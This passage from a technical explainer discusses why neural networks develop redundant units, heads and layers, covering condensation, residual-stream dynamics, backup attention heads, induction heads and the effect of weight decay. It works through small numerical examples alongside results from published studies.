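Discarding units sometimes lowered accuracy, mostly on a few classes, so average accuracy can hide the loss of information that those classes depend on. Nanda and colleagues also trained a new classifier for each subset of units, so their results do not show that the original network would still work with the other units removed.

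### How small initial weights produce copies

Training can also produce clones or near-clones through a process called condensation. The units in a layer turn towards a few shared directions, so a wide layer acts like a much narrower one. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) analysed this in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and small initial weights, using exact gradients over the whole training set and no explicit noise or weight decay.

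Consider a unit with incoming weights w and a single outgoing weight a. Each training step changes them as follows:

new w = w + η × a × d

new a = a + η × (w · d)

Here w · d means multiplying the matching entries of w and d and adding up the results. The vector d is the sum of error × input over the examples on which the unit is active, where the error is the target minus the network's output.

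While the weights are tiny, the network outputs almost zero, so the error on each example is almost equal to the target. This makes d nearly constant, and the same for every unit that is active on the same examples. The part of w along d and the outgoing weight a increase each other, so both grow exponentially, while the part of w perpendicular to d doesn't change. The unit therefore turns towards d, or towards the opposite direction if a is negative.

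For example, suppose there are two inputs, the target is the first input, and two units are active on all the training examples. If the examples are symmetric in the second input, d points along the first. The units start with incoming weights of (0.001, 0.001) and (0.001, −0.001), which are 90 degrees apart, and outgoing weights of 0.001. After the outgoing weights and the incoming weights along d have grown 50-fold, the incoming weights are (0.05, 0.001) and (0.05, −0.001), which are 2.3 degrees apart. The units are now nearly identical, but the network's output is 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.005 times the first input, so the squared error has fallen by only about 1%.

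By the time the network fits the target, the incoming weights are about (0.707, 0.001) and (0.707, −0.001), and both outgoing weights are 0.707. The two units behave like equal paths in the parallel-path model with L = 2. Both grew by the same factor, so neither dominates.

In a real task, units are active on different examples and so have different values of d. As a unit turns, it may become active on new examples, which changes its d. It stops turning when it points along the d for its current set of examples. Only some sets allow this, so there are few directions to settle on. Maennel and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinitely small initial weights and steps, the trained network computes one of a finite number of functions. The training data determine these functions, and adding units does not create new ones.

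They also trained a network with 200 hidden units on five points whose heights alternated between 1 and 0. With small initial weights, the network usually learned a function that joined the points with straight lines. With larger initial weights, the same network learned a much more irregular curve through them.

### Does training copy features it has already learned?

Condensation supports something close to the strong form of the hypothesis, except that the units turn towards a feature before the network has learned it. The remaining error pulls them, so the pull disappears once the network has learned the feature. In the example with two inputs, d shrinks to zero as the output approaches the target. A unit that is still small at that point is not pulled towards the existing feature, and any remaining error will pull it somewhere else.

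Xu, Zhang and Zhou describe an experiment that fits this account. A network with 100 hidden units learned a curve made from four ReLU functions. The units first gathered around a few directions, and the number of directions increased as training went on. Dead units kept their original directions.

Units can also become copies of each other when the task needs them to differ. In Maennel and colleagues' idealized limit, if all the targets are positive and the inputs lie within a certain distance of zero, all the units that matter end up pointing the same way. The network then computes only what a single unit could, which may be too simple to fit the data. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) likewise concludes that this early alignment gives simpler networks but can make the training error harder to reduce. The problem is less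 severe when the weights are small but not infinitely small, because some units still point in other directions and can grow later.

Condensation also occurs outside networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. *On the dynamics of three-layer neural networks* (Chen and Luo, 2024) extends the analysis to a further layer. Xu, Zhang and Zhou also report a small image network whose 32 filters ended up in two opposite directions after training with exact gradients. It correctly classified all its training images of handwritten digits and 97.62% of new ones. However, its initial weights were around a hundred-millionth, far smaller than usual.

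### Large initial weights

If the two units in the example start with incoming weights of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) and outgoing weights of 0.5, the network already outputs half the target. The incoming weights only need to grow to (0.707, 0.5) and (0.707, −0.5). The network then computes the same function as before, again with zero loss, but the units are still 71 degrees apart, so they are not copies.

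In a wide network, many units fit the data together, so each one may barely have to change direction. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, trained a network with 200 hidden units and large initial weights on four points. The data loss reached its minimum after 447 passes through the data, while the units still pointed in scattered directions. They gathered into groups only over tens of thousands of further passes, because weight decay maintained a small error that kept changing their directions. Without weight decay, a wide enough network with large initial weights would fit the data without its units gathering into groups.

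In 2021, Luo, Xu and colleagues found the boundary for very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If the network has m hidden units and all its weights start with a standard deviation of m^(−γ), the boundary is at γ = ½. As m grows, the incoming weights change by a vanishing fraction of their initial size when γ is below ½, but by many times their initial size when γ is above ½, which is where condensation occurs.

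With 100 units, the boundary is at a standard deviation of 0.1. The experiment with four ReLU functions used 0.0001, a thousand times smaller. Xu, Zhang and Zhou place the default initialization schemes in common software at γ = ½, right on the boundary, so we can't predict from this result what an ordinary network will do. They also examined a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and found clear condensation in its last convolutional layer but much less in its first. Small initial weights need not be the reason, since weight decay and dropout can also cause condensation.

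### Learning from a smaller network

In a teacher-student experiment, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. If the student has more hidden units than the teacher, the experimenter knows how many are surplus. *How Gradient Descent Balances Features* (Zhu, Liu and Cevher, 2025) studies this case for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

Xu, Zhang and Zhou study the simplest teacher, which has a single unit. They report that when the inputs are correlated, the student's units first align with each other and then stay aligned. All the active units become copies, even though one would be enough. With larger teachers, Xu, Lin and colleagues found that students trained with weight decay sometimes settled on more directions than the teacher had, so the groups of copies did not correspond one-to-one to the teacher's units.

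Casper and colleagues' small networks were also students, with up to sixteen times as many hidden units as their teachers. The inputs were random and uncorrelated, but the numbers of prunable and redundant units more than doubled each time the width doubled. Redundancy therefore doesn't depend on the kind of structure found in photographs or text.

### Chance overlaps at initialization

Even a network with plenty of spare units may not represent each feature in its own unit. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2023) shows that a unit can come to represent several unrelated features just because of the random initial weights. One unit may happen to start as the best match for two features, and training can then strengthen both matches.

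Such overlaps can be expected even in a layer with sixteen units for every feature. If each of 256 features starts with its best match at random among 4,096 units, each of the 32,640 pairs of features has a 1 in 4,096 chance of sharing a unit, so about eight pairs will share one on average.

Several features sharing one unit is the opposite of redundancy, in which one feature occupies several units. It does show that having enough units does not ensure that gradient descent gives each feature its own. But this sharing also depends on something that favours using few units for each feature. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, noise and penalties that favour sparse activations can both preserve these chance overlaps. A penalty that concentrates each feature on one unit would also work against redundant copies.

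### What surplus leaves open

Width alone is a good explanation for linear redundancy. If the activations in a layer of 200 units vary in only 60 important directions, the layer must have a lot of linear redundancy, whatever its units compute. Clones, however, depend on how training starts and what else acts on the weights. The clearest cases come from shallow networks with unusually small initial weights.

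It is also hard to tell whether a unit is spare. Maennel and colleagues compared ordinary training with a procedure that adds units one at a time, only as the network needs them. The two did about equally well on large sets of handwritten digits, but with fewer examples the ordinary network was more accurate. Averaging several of the grown networks closed much of the gap. The researchers hypothesize that a large network acts partly as an average of smaller ones. If so, units that look unnecessary on the training data may reduce errors on new data.

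The hypothesis is less convincing for large language models because they never fit their training text perfectly, so there may always be some error left for an extra unit to reduce. Condensation also concerns units in the same layer that receive the same input. It could help explain why two attention heads in one layer do similar work, but not why a head in a later layer takes over when an earlier one is missing.

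## The additive residual stream: many components answering one error signal

The residual stream may help explain why components in different layers do similar work, because it lets them act in parallel. In a conventional network, a unit in layer 5 can affect the output only through the later layers. In a transformer, a head in layer 5 and a head in layer 9 both add to the same running sum, so either can raise a logit without the other.

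### One error signal for every component

Suppose the stream at some point is the sum of the outputs of n components, y = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. A small change in any one output changes y by the same amount, so the gradient of the loss with respect to each output equals the gradient with respect to y.

With the usual loss for language models, the upward push on the correct token's logit is 1 minus the probability the model gives that token. If the answer is "Mary" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the push is 0.8. Every head that writes to the stream receives this same push, apart from the final rescaling, whether or not another head is already copying the name. So all the heads that can raise the logit start doing so together. When the probability reaches 0.95, the push falls to 0.05 for all of them, and learning slows, whatever share of the logit each head contributes by then.

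Components in different layers don't receive exactly the same error signal, because an early component's output also affects the later components that read it. *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) describes two parts of the gradient that passes back through a layer. One part arrives unchanged along the skip connection, which carries the stream past the layer, and the other depends on how the layer responds to its input. Without the skip connection, only the second part remains.

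### How far a small head start grows

How much each component contributes depends on more than the shared error, as the parallel-path model shows. Suppose two paths are trained with exact gradients and very small steps. Every weight starts at 0.10 in the first path and 0.09 in the second. As before, each weight grows at a rate equal to the shared error, 1 − s, times the product of the other weights in its path.

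If each path has one weight (L = 1), no other weights scale its gradient, so both paths grow at the same rate. The difference between them stays at 0.01, and they finish at 0.505 and 0.495.

With two weights per path, each weight grows in proportion to its partner, which has the same value. The weights in both paths therefore grow by the same percentage, and their ratio stays at 10 to 9. A path's contribution is the square of its weight, so the contributions end in the ratio 100 to 81, or about 0.55 and 0.45.

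With three weights per path, the growth rate depends on the square of the weight. The first path's weights start 11% larger and grow 23% faster, so its lead widens. The difference between the reciprocals of the weights stays constant at 1/0.09 − 1/0.10 = 1.11. Training stops when the weights are about 0.965 and 0.466. Their cubes, 0.90 and 0.10, are the contributions of the two paths.

| Weights in each path | First path's share at the start | First path's share at the end |
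|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6% | 50.5% |
| 2 | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 89.9% |
| 4 | 60.4% | 99.8% |

Addition therefore produces nearly equal copies on shallow paths, while on deep ones a single path ends up with almost all of the total. Smaller starting weights make the split on deep paths more uneven. If the three-weight paths start at 0.010 and 0.009, the ratio is the same as before, but the first path ends with 99.9% because its lead has longer to grow. With two weights per path, the split stays at 55 to 45.

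Shi and colleagues found the same contrast between shallow and deep paths when the paths used matrices and random starting weights. In the limit of infinite width, the starting differences vanish and the paths share each feature evenly, but any finite network has some difference that depth can amplify. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) shows that when one of two paths has a temporary deficit early in training, the other learns more of the feature, and that this effect grows with depth.

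It isn't obvious which row of the table a transformer resembles. An MLP unit has incoming and outgoing weights, like a path with L = 2. A head also copies information through two matrices, but two more determine where it attends. The head is useful only if both its attention and its copying are right, so it is more like a deeper path.

### Races between pathways

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) describes learning as a race between pathways. The networks it studies are linear except for gates that turn pathways on or off for each input. The researchers set these gates by hand instead of training them.

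Suppose such a network must map each of 10 kinds of input to each of 10 kinds of output, which makes 100 tasks. It could use a separate pathway for each task or send all 100 through the same hidden weights. Every task that uses a weight adds to that weight's gradient, so the shared hidden weights learn 100 times as fast as hidden weights of the same size that serve only one task. The shared pathway removes most of the error before the separate ones have grown.

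Here a pathway dominates because more tasks use it, not because its weights start larger, as in the two-path calculation. This reduces duplication, since one representation replaces up to 100. But with large initial weights, each kind of input kept its own random representation. The shared solution also dominated reliably only when training covered about 40% of the combinations of input and output.

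### Residual networks as ensembles of short paths

Residual connections became popular in image classifiers called residual networks, where each block of layers adds its output to the running sum. With two blocks, the output is

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)).

The signal can pass through neither block, either one, or both, which makes four paths. Each further block doubles the number.

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), Veit, Wilber and Belongie trained a 110-layer network with 54 blocks and then deleted one block at a time. Deleting a block had no noticeable effect on accuracy, except for the few blocks that reduce the resolution of the image. Deleting any layer of a conventional 15-layer network reduced its accuracy to chance.

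The residual network was trained without stochastic depth, and adding stochastic depth made it only slightly more resilient to losing blocks. This is good evidence that a network can tolerate the loss of whole blocks even if none were dropped during training.

Veit and colleagues compare the network to an ensemble, a group of models that make a prediction together. As they deleted or reordered more blocks, the error rose smoothly. They also found that almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. Deleting one block removes half of all paths, but only 10 in 54 of those that pass through ten blocks.

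The paths are not independent models, however, because they all reuse the same 54 blocks. The network's tolerance of deletion also does not show that the blocks are copies. Suppose ten blocks each add 0.1 to the score for "dog", and the network answers "dog" if the score is above 0.5. Deleting any four blocks would not change the answer, even if one block detects ears, another fur and another a tail.

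The comparison with the conventional network is also uneven. One block is a much smaller part of a 110-layer network than one layer is of a 15-layer network. Deleting a layer from the conventional network gives the next layer a kind of input it never received in training, so the damage may be weak evidence about redundancy.

*Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) gives more direct evidence that many blocks can work in parallel. A 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.61% and 6.37% for two versions of the 110-layer network with the same number of parameters. Some depth still helped, since an 8-layer version with 23 parallel functions per block had an error of 7.37%.

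### Layers that correct the current guess

*Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) proposed that successive layers refine their estimates of the same features instead of each computing new ones. A later layer's contribution would then depend on what earlier layers had already done, so removing one could make another contribute more. This shouldn't happen if components simply add their contributions.

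In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) made this idea more precise. If a block adds a small output F to the stream, then

loss after the block ≈ loss before it + F · (slope of the loss with respect to the stream).

To reduce the loss, F must point against the slope. The block then takes something like a gradient descent step on the activations instead of the weights.

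In the image classifiers tested, the blocks' outputs pointed against the gradient of the loss on average, most strongly in later blocks. In two of the four designs, the first few blocks changed the stream greatly, and deleting the first one severely hurt performance. The later blocks made small changes, and many of the images they corrected were borderline.

The direction of the outputs is weak evidence for refinement, because any small output that lowers the loss must point against the loss gradient, even if it contributes an entirely new feature. Jastrzębski and colleagues also trained networks whose blocks shared weights, and the results were worse unless the researchers adjusted the method. If later blocks all did the same computation, they should be able to share one set of weights without this problem.

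Rushing and Nanda apply the idea to language models and call it the "iterative inference hypothesis". On this view, the stream holds an estimate of the final output, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Suppose a logit should be 1, and three heads in successive layers each add half of what is still missing. They add 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, for a total of 0.875. Without the first head, the second adds 0.5 and the third 0.25, for a total of 0.75. The first head's direct effect was 0.5, but removing it lowers the total by only 0.125, even though neither of the other heads is specifically a backup.

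The shared error signal doesn't guarantee this behaviour. The gradient used in training depends on the right answer, which isn't available when the model is in use, so a later head can then respond only to cues in the residual stream. It must have learned to respond to those cues by training on ordinary text, where earlier heads do the task in some cases and not in others.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that the cues might be two marks left by earlier components. An early component marks that a name needs copying, and the first head able to copy it does so and marks the task as done. If an experimenter removed that head, the first mark would remain but the second would never appear, so a later head would copy the name.

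### Evidence for and against iterative inference

To test whether heads respond to their own output, Rushing and Nanda added a head's output to the stream that the same head reads. Some heads then contributed less, in proportion to the amount added. These "self-repressing" heads behave as if their task were already done. One is in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 Small.

But the same test found self-reinforcing heads, which contributed more, and heads that showed both behaviors. Self-repression has other possible explanations. For example, a copy suppression head lowers a prediction, so adding its output to its own input leaves it less to suppress.

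In the second experiment, Rushing and Nanda fed the backup name movers in GPT-2 small the stream that the name movers read, and the backups began to copy the name. The early stream must therefore already contain whatever the backups use to do this.

This rules out the idea that the backups depend on a failure signal from some intermediate component. It is weaker evidence that a "done" mark exists, because replacing the stream this way is the same as zeroing every component in between, including the name movers. The backups might be responding to the loss of any of these.

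However, Rushing and Nanda say that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal. An induction head continues a repeated pattern by predicting B after "A B … A". It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds information about the preceding token to each position. The induction head can then find the position that follows the earlier A.

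They suggest that these tasks may be so basic that particular heads do them on every text. If so, later heads would have few examples of the task left undone, and so little chance to learn what to do in that case. Other tasks may need too many steps for several layers to repeat them. The hypothesis may therefore fit only some heads, such as name movers.

### Why several induction heads form

A model can lack repair and still have several induction heads. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found several in small transformers trained without dropout. Each model had two layers, with eight attention heads in each and no MLPs. Its input was two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a picture of one of the two characters again. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model had to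 find the matching picture and copy its label.

For a long time the model chose randomly between the two labels, with 50% accuracy. Its accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer. All eight heads in that layer attended more to the correct label than to the wrong one, Head 3 most strongly.

Removing any head except Head 3 had almost no effect on accuracy. But with Head 3 removed, the other seven together were still right about 98% of the time, as was Head 3 alone, so the first result doesn't show that the other heads did nothing.

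These heads are in the same layer, so none can change its output when another is removed. Their contributions add up to more than the task needs. If four heads raise the correct logit above the wrong one by 3, 1, 1 and 1, the total margin is 6, and the answer stays correct if any one of them is removed. Singh and colleagues therefore warn against relying only on removing single heads. They also tested each second-layer head with all the others in that layer turned off, which showed much more clearly what each could do.

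Next, they trained the model from the same starting weights with only one second-layer head active throughout. Each of the eight heads learned the task almost perfectly, but a little later than the full set did. The extra heads weren't necessary, though they seem to have made learning faster.

In the parallel-path model, more paths can speed up learning because their starting contributions add up. With two weights per path, all starting at 0.10, and a step size of 0.01, one path takes about 230 steps to get halfway to the target, while eight paths take about 120. Each path grows because the shared error gives its weights a nonzero gradient, not because having more paths speeds up learning.

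Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads may be racing to reduce the loss. Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone and became the strongest head in the full model. But the order in which the other heads emerged did not match how fast they learned alone. Head 1 was the third slowest on its own but the second to emerge in the full model, perhaps helped by the presence of Head 3.

### What clamping shows about the race

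One way Head 3 could help is through the first layer. Singh and colleagues found three previous-token heads there, which fed the induction heads in a many-to-many pattern.

One experiment used clamping, which sets chosen activations to fixed values throughout training, to see which parts of the circuit delayed learning. Unlike ablating a finished model, clamping lets the rest of the network learn around the clamped part. In the model used, Head 3 was the only active head in the second layer.

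When Singh and colleagues supplied the previous-token computation, the rapid fall in the loss came after about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000, but it was still sudden. When they also supplied the matching of pictures, the model learned to copy labels smoothly, without a plateau. They conclude that the first-layer computation, the matching and the copying have to develop together. In their toy version, the output is the product of these three parts, so progress is slow until all of them have grown.

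A product of three parts resembles a path with L = 3, where the leader should take about 90%. But if the heads share the first part, the model changes to

s = u × (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂),

where u is the shared first-layer weight and a and b are each head's matching and copying weights. Both heads' weights now grow by the same percentage, whatever the value of u. If they start at 0.10 and 0.09, they finish with the 55 to 45 split of two-weight paths. Sharing the early computation can therefore keep several later copies alive. Real attention heads are not linear, so this is only a plausible explanation for the results.

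### Redundancy across layers in large models

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) also finds that many layers in large language models do similar work, and argues that they reduce the loss mostly by averaging out errors. If the layers' errors are independent, they partly cancel, as in the earlier example of two heads. One part of the loss should then fall in inverse proportion to depth, as the paper reports. This fits the idea that redundancy reduces the finished network's error.

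*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that larger models effectively use more layers, but about the same proportion of their total. Neither harder tasks nor training to reason at length increased the number of layers used. The paper suggests that larger models repeat the same pattern over more layers instead of using the extra depth for new kinds of computation.

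Some of the apparent redundancy comes from addition. Suppose each layer adds an unrelated vector of length 1. The stream after 20 layers then has a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the stream after 21, even though the layers computed nothing in common. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares trained models with a null baseline and concludes that the stream's redundancy across depth comes from the architecture rather than a fault of training. It also cites earlier work in which neighbouring layers looked over 99% similar, but much less so after the researchers removed the part carried over by the stream.

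Normalization contributes too. In the same example, the stream has a length of about 5 after 25 layers and 10 after 100, so each new vector of length 1 matters less than the last. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) discusses research that attributes part of the redundancy of deep layers to this kind of effect. It also cites studies in which models kept most of their performance after losing up to half of their deeper layers, but warns that a layer with a small contribution may still compute something useful.

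### Networks with and without residual connections

The obvious test is to train matched networks with and without residual connections and compare how redundant they become. No published experiment appears to have done this. Several studies train or test transformers both ways, but they measure other things. *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* reports the loss of small language models with both, one, or neither of the skip connections in each layer. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) reports lower training error with residual connections than without.

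The closest result comes from *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026), which covers 48 training runs of small image transformers. It measures effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which a layer's activations vary. In nine-layer models without residual connections, effective rank fell from about 39.7 in the first block to 11.3 at its lowest point, while models with residual connections kept a much higher rank. Among layers of equal width, those with lower effective rank have more linear redundancy. Residual connections may therefore reduce redundancy within a layer even if they increase duplication between layers, but the experiment did not test whether one layer could replace another.

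Redundancy is hard to compare fairly between networks with and without residual connections because removing the connections also makes networks harder to train. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) cites experiments in which vision transformers failed to train without the residual connections around attention. It also cites work in which transformers with neither residual connections nor normalization did learn, but needed specially modified attention and about five times as many steps. If one network has learned much less than the other, a difference in redundancy could come from what each has learned rather than how its components are connected.

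## Whether weight decay favours copies

For plain gradient descent, weight decay is the same as adding (λ/2) × (sum of all squared weights) to the loss, where λ sets the strength. This penalty could plausibly either encourage copies or remove them. Because the weights are squared, dividing a job between two routes seems to reduce the penalty. Two weights of 0.5 add 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 to the sum, while a single weight of 1 adds 1² = 1. But a spare unit brings extra weights, and each of them adds to the penalty, so weight decay ought to remove whatever the network can do without.

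### How the cost of a copy depends on depth

In the parallel-path model, either expectation can be right. Suppose a path contributes c to the total s. For a given c, the sum of the squares of its L weights is lowest when they all have the same size, |c|^(1/L). The path then costs L × |c|^(2/L). If k paths contribute 1/k each, the total cost is

k × L × (1/k)^(2/L) = L × k^(1 − 2/L).

| Weights in each path | One path | Two equal paths | Ten equal paths |
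|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.78 | 6.46 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.66 | 12.65 |

With one weight per path, copies of a feature reduce the weight decay penalty. With two weights per path, the number of copies doesn't affect the penalty. With three or more, the penalty is lowest when a single path carries the feature.

At L = 2 the penalty is 2 × (|c₁| + |c₂| + …), so any split into positive shares has a penalty of 2. Shares that partly cancel have a higher penalty; for 1.5 and −0.5 it is 4. Weight decay therefore favours neither one unit nor two clones that split its output into positive shares, but it disfavours clones whose outputs partly cancel, like the earlier pair with outgoing weights of 10.5 and −9.5.

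Published results for linear networks with full weight matrices have the same form. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) shows that the lowest weight-decay penalty for representing a matrix with L layers is L times the sum of its singular values, each first raised to the power 2/L. The singular values measure how strongly the matrix transmits a signal in each of its separate directions. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) points out that this penalty is nonconvex for L above 2, so a mixture of two solutions can have a higher penalty than either one, as an even split between two three-weight paths does.

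Training need not find the cheapest solution, but near an even split weight decay pulls the same way as the costs. If one path's weights are slightly larger than the other's, the gap between them changes at a rate of (L − 2) × λ times its size. It shrinks for L = 1, stays the same for L = 2 and grows for L = 3. In the earlier race between paths starting at 0.10 and 0.09, the two-weight paths would stay at 55 to 45 however long weight decay acted. The three-weight paths, which plain gradient descent left at 90 to 10, would slowly move to 100 to 0. (A preference for flat regions of the loss would push deep paths the other way, towards copies.)

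### A duplicated ReLU unit and a duplicated attention head

A ReLU unit behaves like a path with two weights, because doubling its incoming weights doubles its activation. A unit whose incoming and outgoing weights both have size 1 has a penalty of 2. Two clones with weights of size 0.707 on both sides produce the same output and have the same total penalty. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index* (2023) cites the general result for networks with one hidden layer. Once each unit is rescaled so that its incoming weights have length 1, minimizing the penalty amounts to minimizing the sum of the sizes of the outgoing weights. Splitting an outgoing weight of 1 into 0.3 and 0.7 between two clones leaves that sum unchanged.

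An attention head has two such products. The product of its query and key matrices determines where it attends, and the product of its value and output matrices determines what it copies. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, proved that at any local minimum, a squared penalty on two multiplied matrices is equivalent to a penalty on the sum of the singular values of their product. This is the L = 2 case again, so two heads that attend to the same place can share the copying without increasing the penalty.

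The copies can't share the attention in the same way. A head converts its scores into proportions with a softmax, which depends on how far apart the scores are. Scores of 4 and 0 put 98% of the attention on the first token, but halving them to 2 and 0 reduces this to 88%. Each copy therefore needs full-sized query and key matrices. Suppose the squared weights in each product of two matrices sum to 2. One head has a query-key product and a value-output product, for a total of 4. Two heads need a query-key product each but can split the value-output product, for a total of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Weight decay adds λ/2 times this total to the loss, so a second head would have to lower the rest of the loss by at least λ to offset its penalty.

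Weight decay should also remove components that are never used. If a head's weights have no effect on the loss, they receive no gradient, and decay shrinks them towards zero. A backup head that survives long enough training with weight decay has therefore probably been useful on some training texts. This fits Rushing and Nanda's observation that backup name movers sometimes move names in the intact model.

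### Random chunks of the last layer

The most direct test of weight decay and redundancy is in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021). They trained wide image classifiers without dropout, then kept a random subset of the units in the last hidden layer and set the rest to zero. They tried 500 random subsets of each size. They did not retrain any weights, which makes the test stricter than the earlier one by Nanda and colleagues, who trained a new classifier for every subset.

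One network classified handwritten digits as odd or even, and others classified the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Above a critical size, a chunk performed about as well as a complete network of the same width. This size was about 50 of 512 units for the digits, 100 of 512 for CIFAR-10 and 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100. Chunks above this size still classified almost all of the training images correctly.

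Larger chunks made fewer errors on new images. Their excess error relative to an ensemble of 20 of the widest networks fell roughly as the chunk size to the power −1/2, so a chunk four times as large had about half the excess error. Averaging independent measurements reduces their typical error at the same rate, so Doimo and colleagues suggest that wide networks improve by averaging many noisy estimates of the same features.

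The exponent alone is weak evidence for this. Averaging n independent estimates reduces the typical error as n^(−1/2) and the squared error as 1/n, and it isn't obvious which rate the classification error should follow. Doimo and colleagues cite earlier work on the digit task in which the error fell as one over the width without weight decay.

A second test gives better support. It used a linear formula to predict the whole layer's activations from those in a chunk. For chunks above the critical size, the prediction was almost perfect, and the small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between units. If the chunk had lacked a feature that many units represent, the errors in those units would have been correlated, but they looked like separate noise in each unit.

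Doimo and colleagues call a chunk above the critical size a "clone", meaning a group of units that together carry the information in the whole layer. No unit in a clone needs to have the same activations as any other. In the earlier example of four units computing a + b, a − b, 2a + b and a + 2b, any two would form a clone. The result therefore shows extensive linear redundancy, but not duplicated units. By this measure, the CIFAR-10 network was wide enough for about five clones.

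### When the redundant chunks appear

When Doimo and colleagues retrained two networks of different designs on CIFAR-10 without weight decay, the redundant chunks did not appear. The error of the chunks no longer followed the −1/2 law, and the prediction errors stayed correlated throughout training. This is good evidence that weight decay affects redundancy in these networks, though it doesn't show how much decay is needed. Casper and colleagues had found that weight decay made only a modest difference, but they measured how fast the number of redundant units grew with width, not whether random chunks could replace the layer.

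The chunks also became interchangeable only late in training. In one CIFAR-10 network, the correlations between prediction errors fell gradually until epoch 160 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when the whole network reached zero training error. Over the next 20 epochs, the chunks reached nearly zero training error too, and the error on new images fell slightly. Doimo and colleagues conclude that this kind of redundancy requires interpolation, meaning zero training error. But the learning rate was also falling on a fixed schedule and was about a tenth of its initial value by epoch 160, so the timing doesn't show whether interpolation or the lower learning rate was responsible.

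Doimo and colleagues found none of these signs of redundancy on ImageNet. Their widest ResNet50 had 8,192 units in its last hidden layer but still misclassified about 8% of its training images. The error of its chunks fell faster than the −1/2 law predicts, and even a chunk of 4,096 units could not reproduce all the relevant variation in the layer. They attribute this to the network's failure to interpolate its training data.

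Other differences could also explain it. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the last layer has to represent many more distinctions. The decay setting was also lower, at 0.00004 compared with 0.0005 on CIFAR-10. But total shrinkage also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and both were larger on ImageNet. If momentum was the same, decay still had about 60% as much cumulative effect there as on CIFAR-10.

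Nanda and colleagues found that a fifth of ResNet50's last layer was nearly enough for CIFAR-10. This doesn't contradict the lack of redundancy on ImageNet, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes.

Doimo and colleagues also fixed the last layer at 128 units and widened the layers before it. Redundancy still appeared, and 16 of those units, chosen at random, were enough to fit the training images. But when they widened only the last layer of a narrow network, the error on new images did not improve. The surplus width that matters is therefore across the whole network, not only in the last layer.

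### Why weight decay might be needed

Weight decay may favour copies because it removes what remains of the random initial weights. Two units from an earlier example ended training with incoming weights of (0.707, 0.5) and (0.707, −0.5) and outgoing weights of 0.707. The second entries cancel in the output, so they don't affect the loss and plain gradient descent doesn't change them. Weight decay shrinks them at every step, while the gradient maintains the useful first entries. The units become identical, and the sum of their squared weights falls from 2.5 to 2.

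At a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, plain gradient descent would take about 14,000 steps to halve such a leftover. In a layer of 512 units, the leftovers could point in hundreds of different directions, so a chunk of 100 units couldn't reproduce them all. This would explain why the prediction errors stay large and correlated without weight decay.

Direct evidence supports parts of this account. Kobayashi and colleagues proved that weight decay makes any initial imbalance between two multiplied matrices shrink exponentially, at a rate proportional to λ. Without weight decay, the imbalance would never change in the idealized limit of very small steps. Xu, Lin and colleagues trained a wide network from large initial weights, and it formed groups of aligned units only because weight decay continued to act after the network had fitted the data.

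*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that swapping two units in a layer leaves the network's function unchanged. Because of this symmetry, moving two nearly identical units slightly apart in opposite directions changes the task loss only in proportion to the square of the difference between them. The weight decay penalty grows with the same square. If the difference lowers the task loss by less than it raises the penalty, training makes the units more alike. The paper compared networks trained with and without weight decay and found that decay favoured solutions with identical units.

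However, Doimo and colleagues did not measure what was left over from initialization, so it has not been proven that erasing it made the chunks interchangeable. Another explanation is neural collapse, in which the last layer represents all training images of a class in almost the same way. A layer that has collapsed on ten classes has only about ten activation patterns, and a fairly small random chunk can reproduce them.

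Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) proved in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* that gradient descent with weight decay leads to neural collapse in wide networks that end in at least two linear layers. Their proof relies on low training error and on balance between the linear layers, which weight decay provides. These resemble the two conditions that Doimo and colleagues found necessary. If collapse causes the redundancy, the layer is redundant because it represents few distinctions, and its units need not have become copies of one another.

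### Many frequencies for one sum

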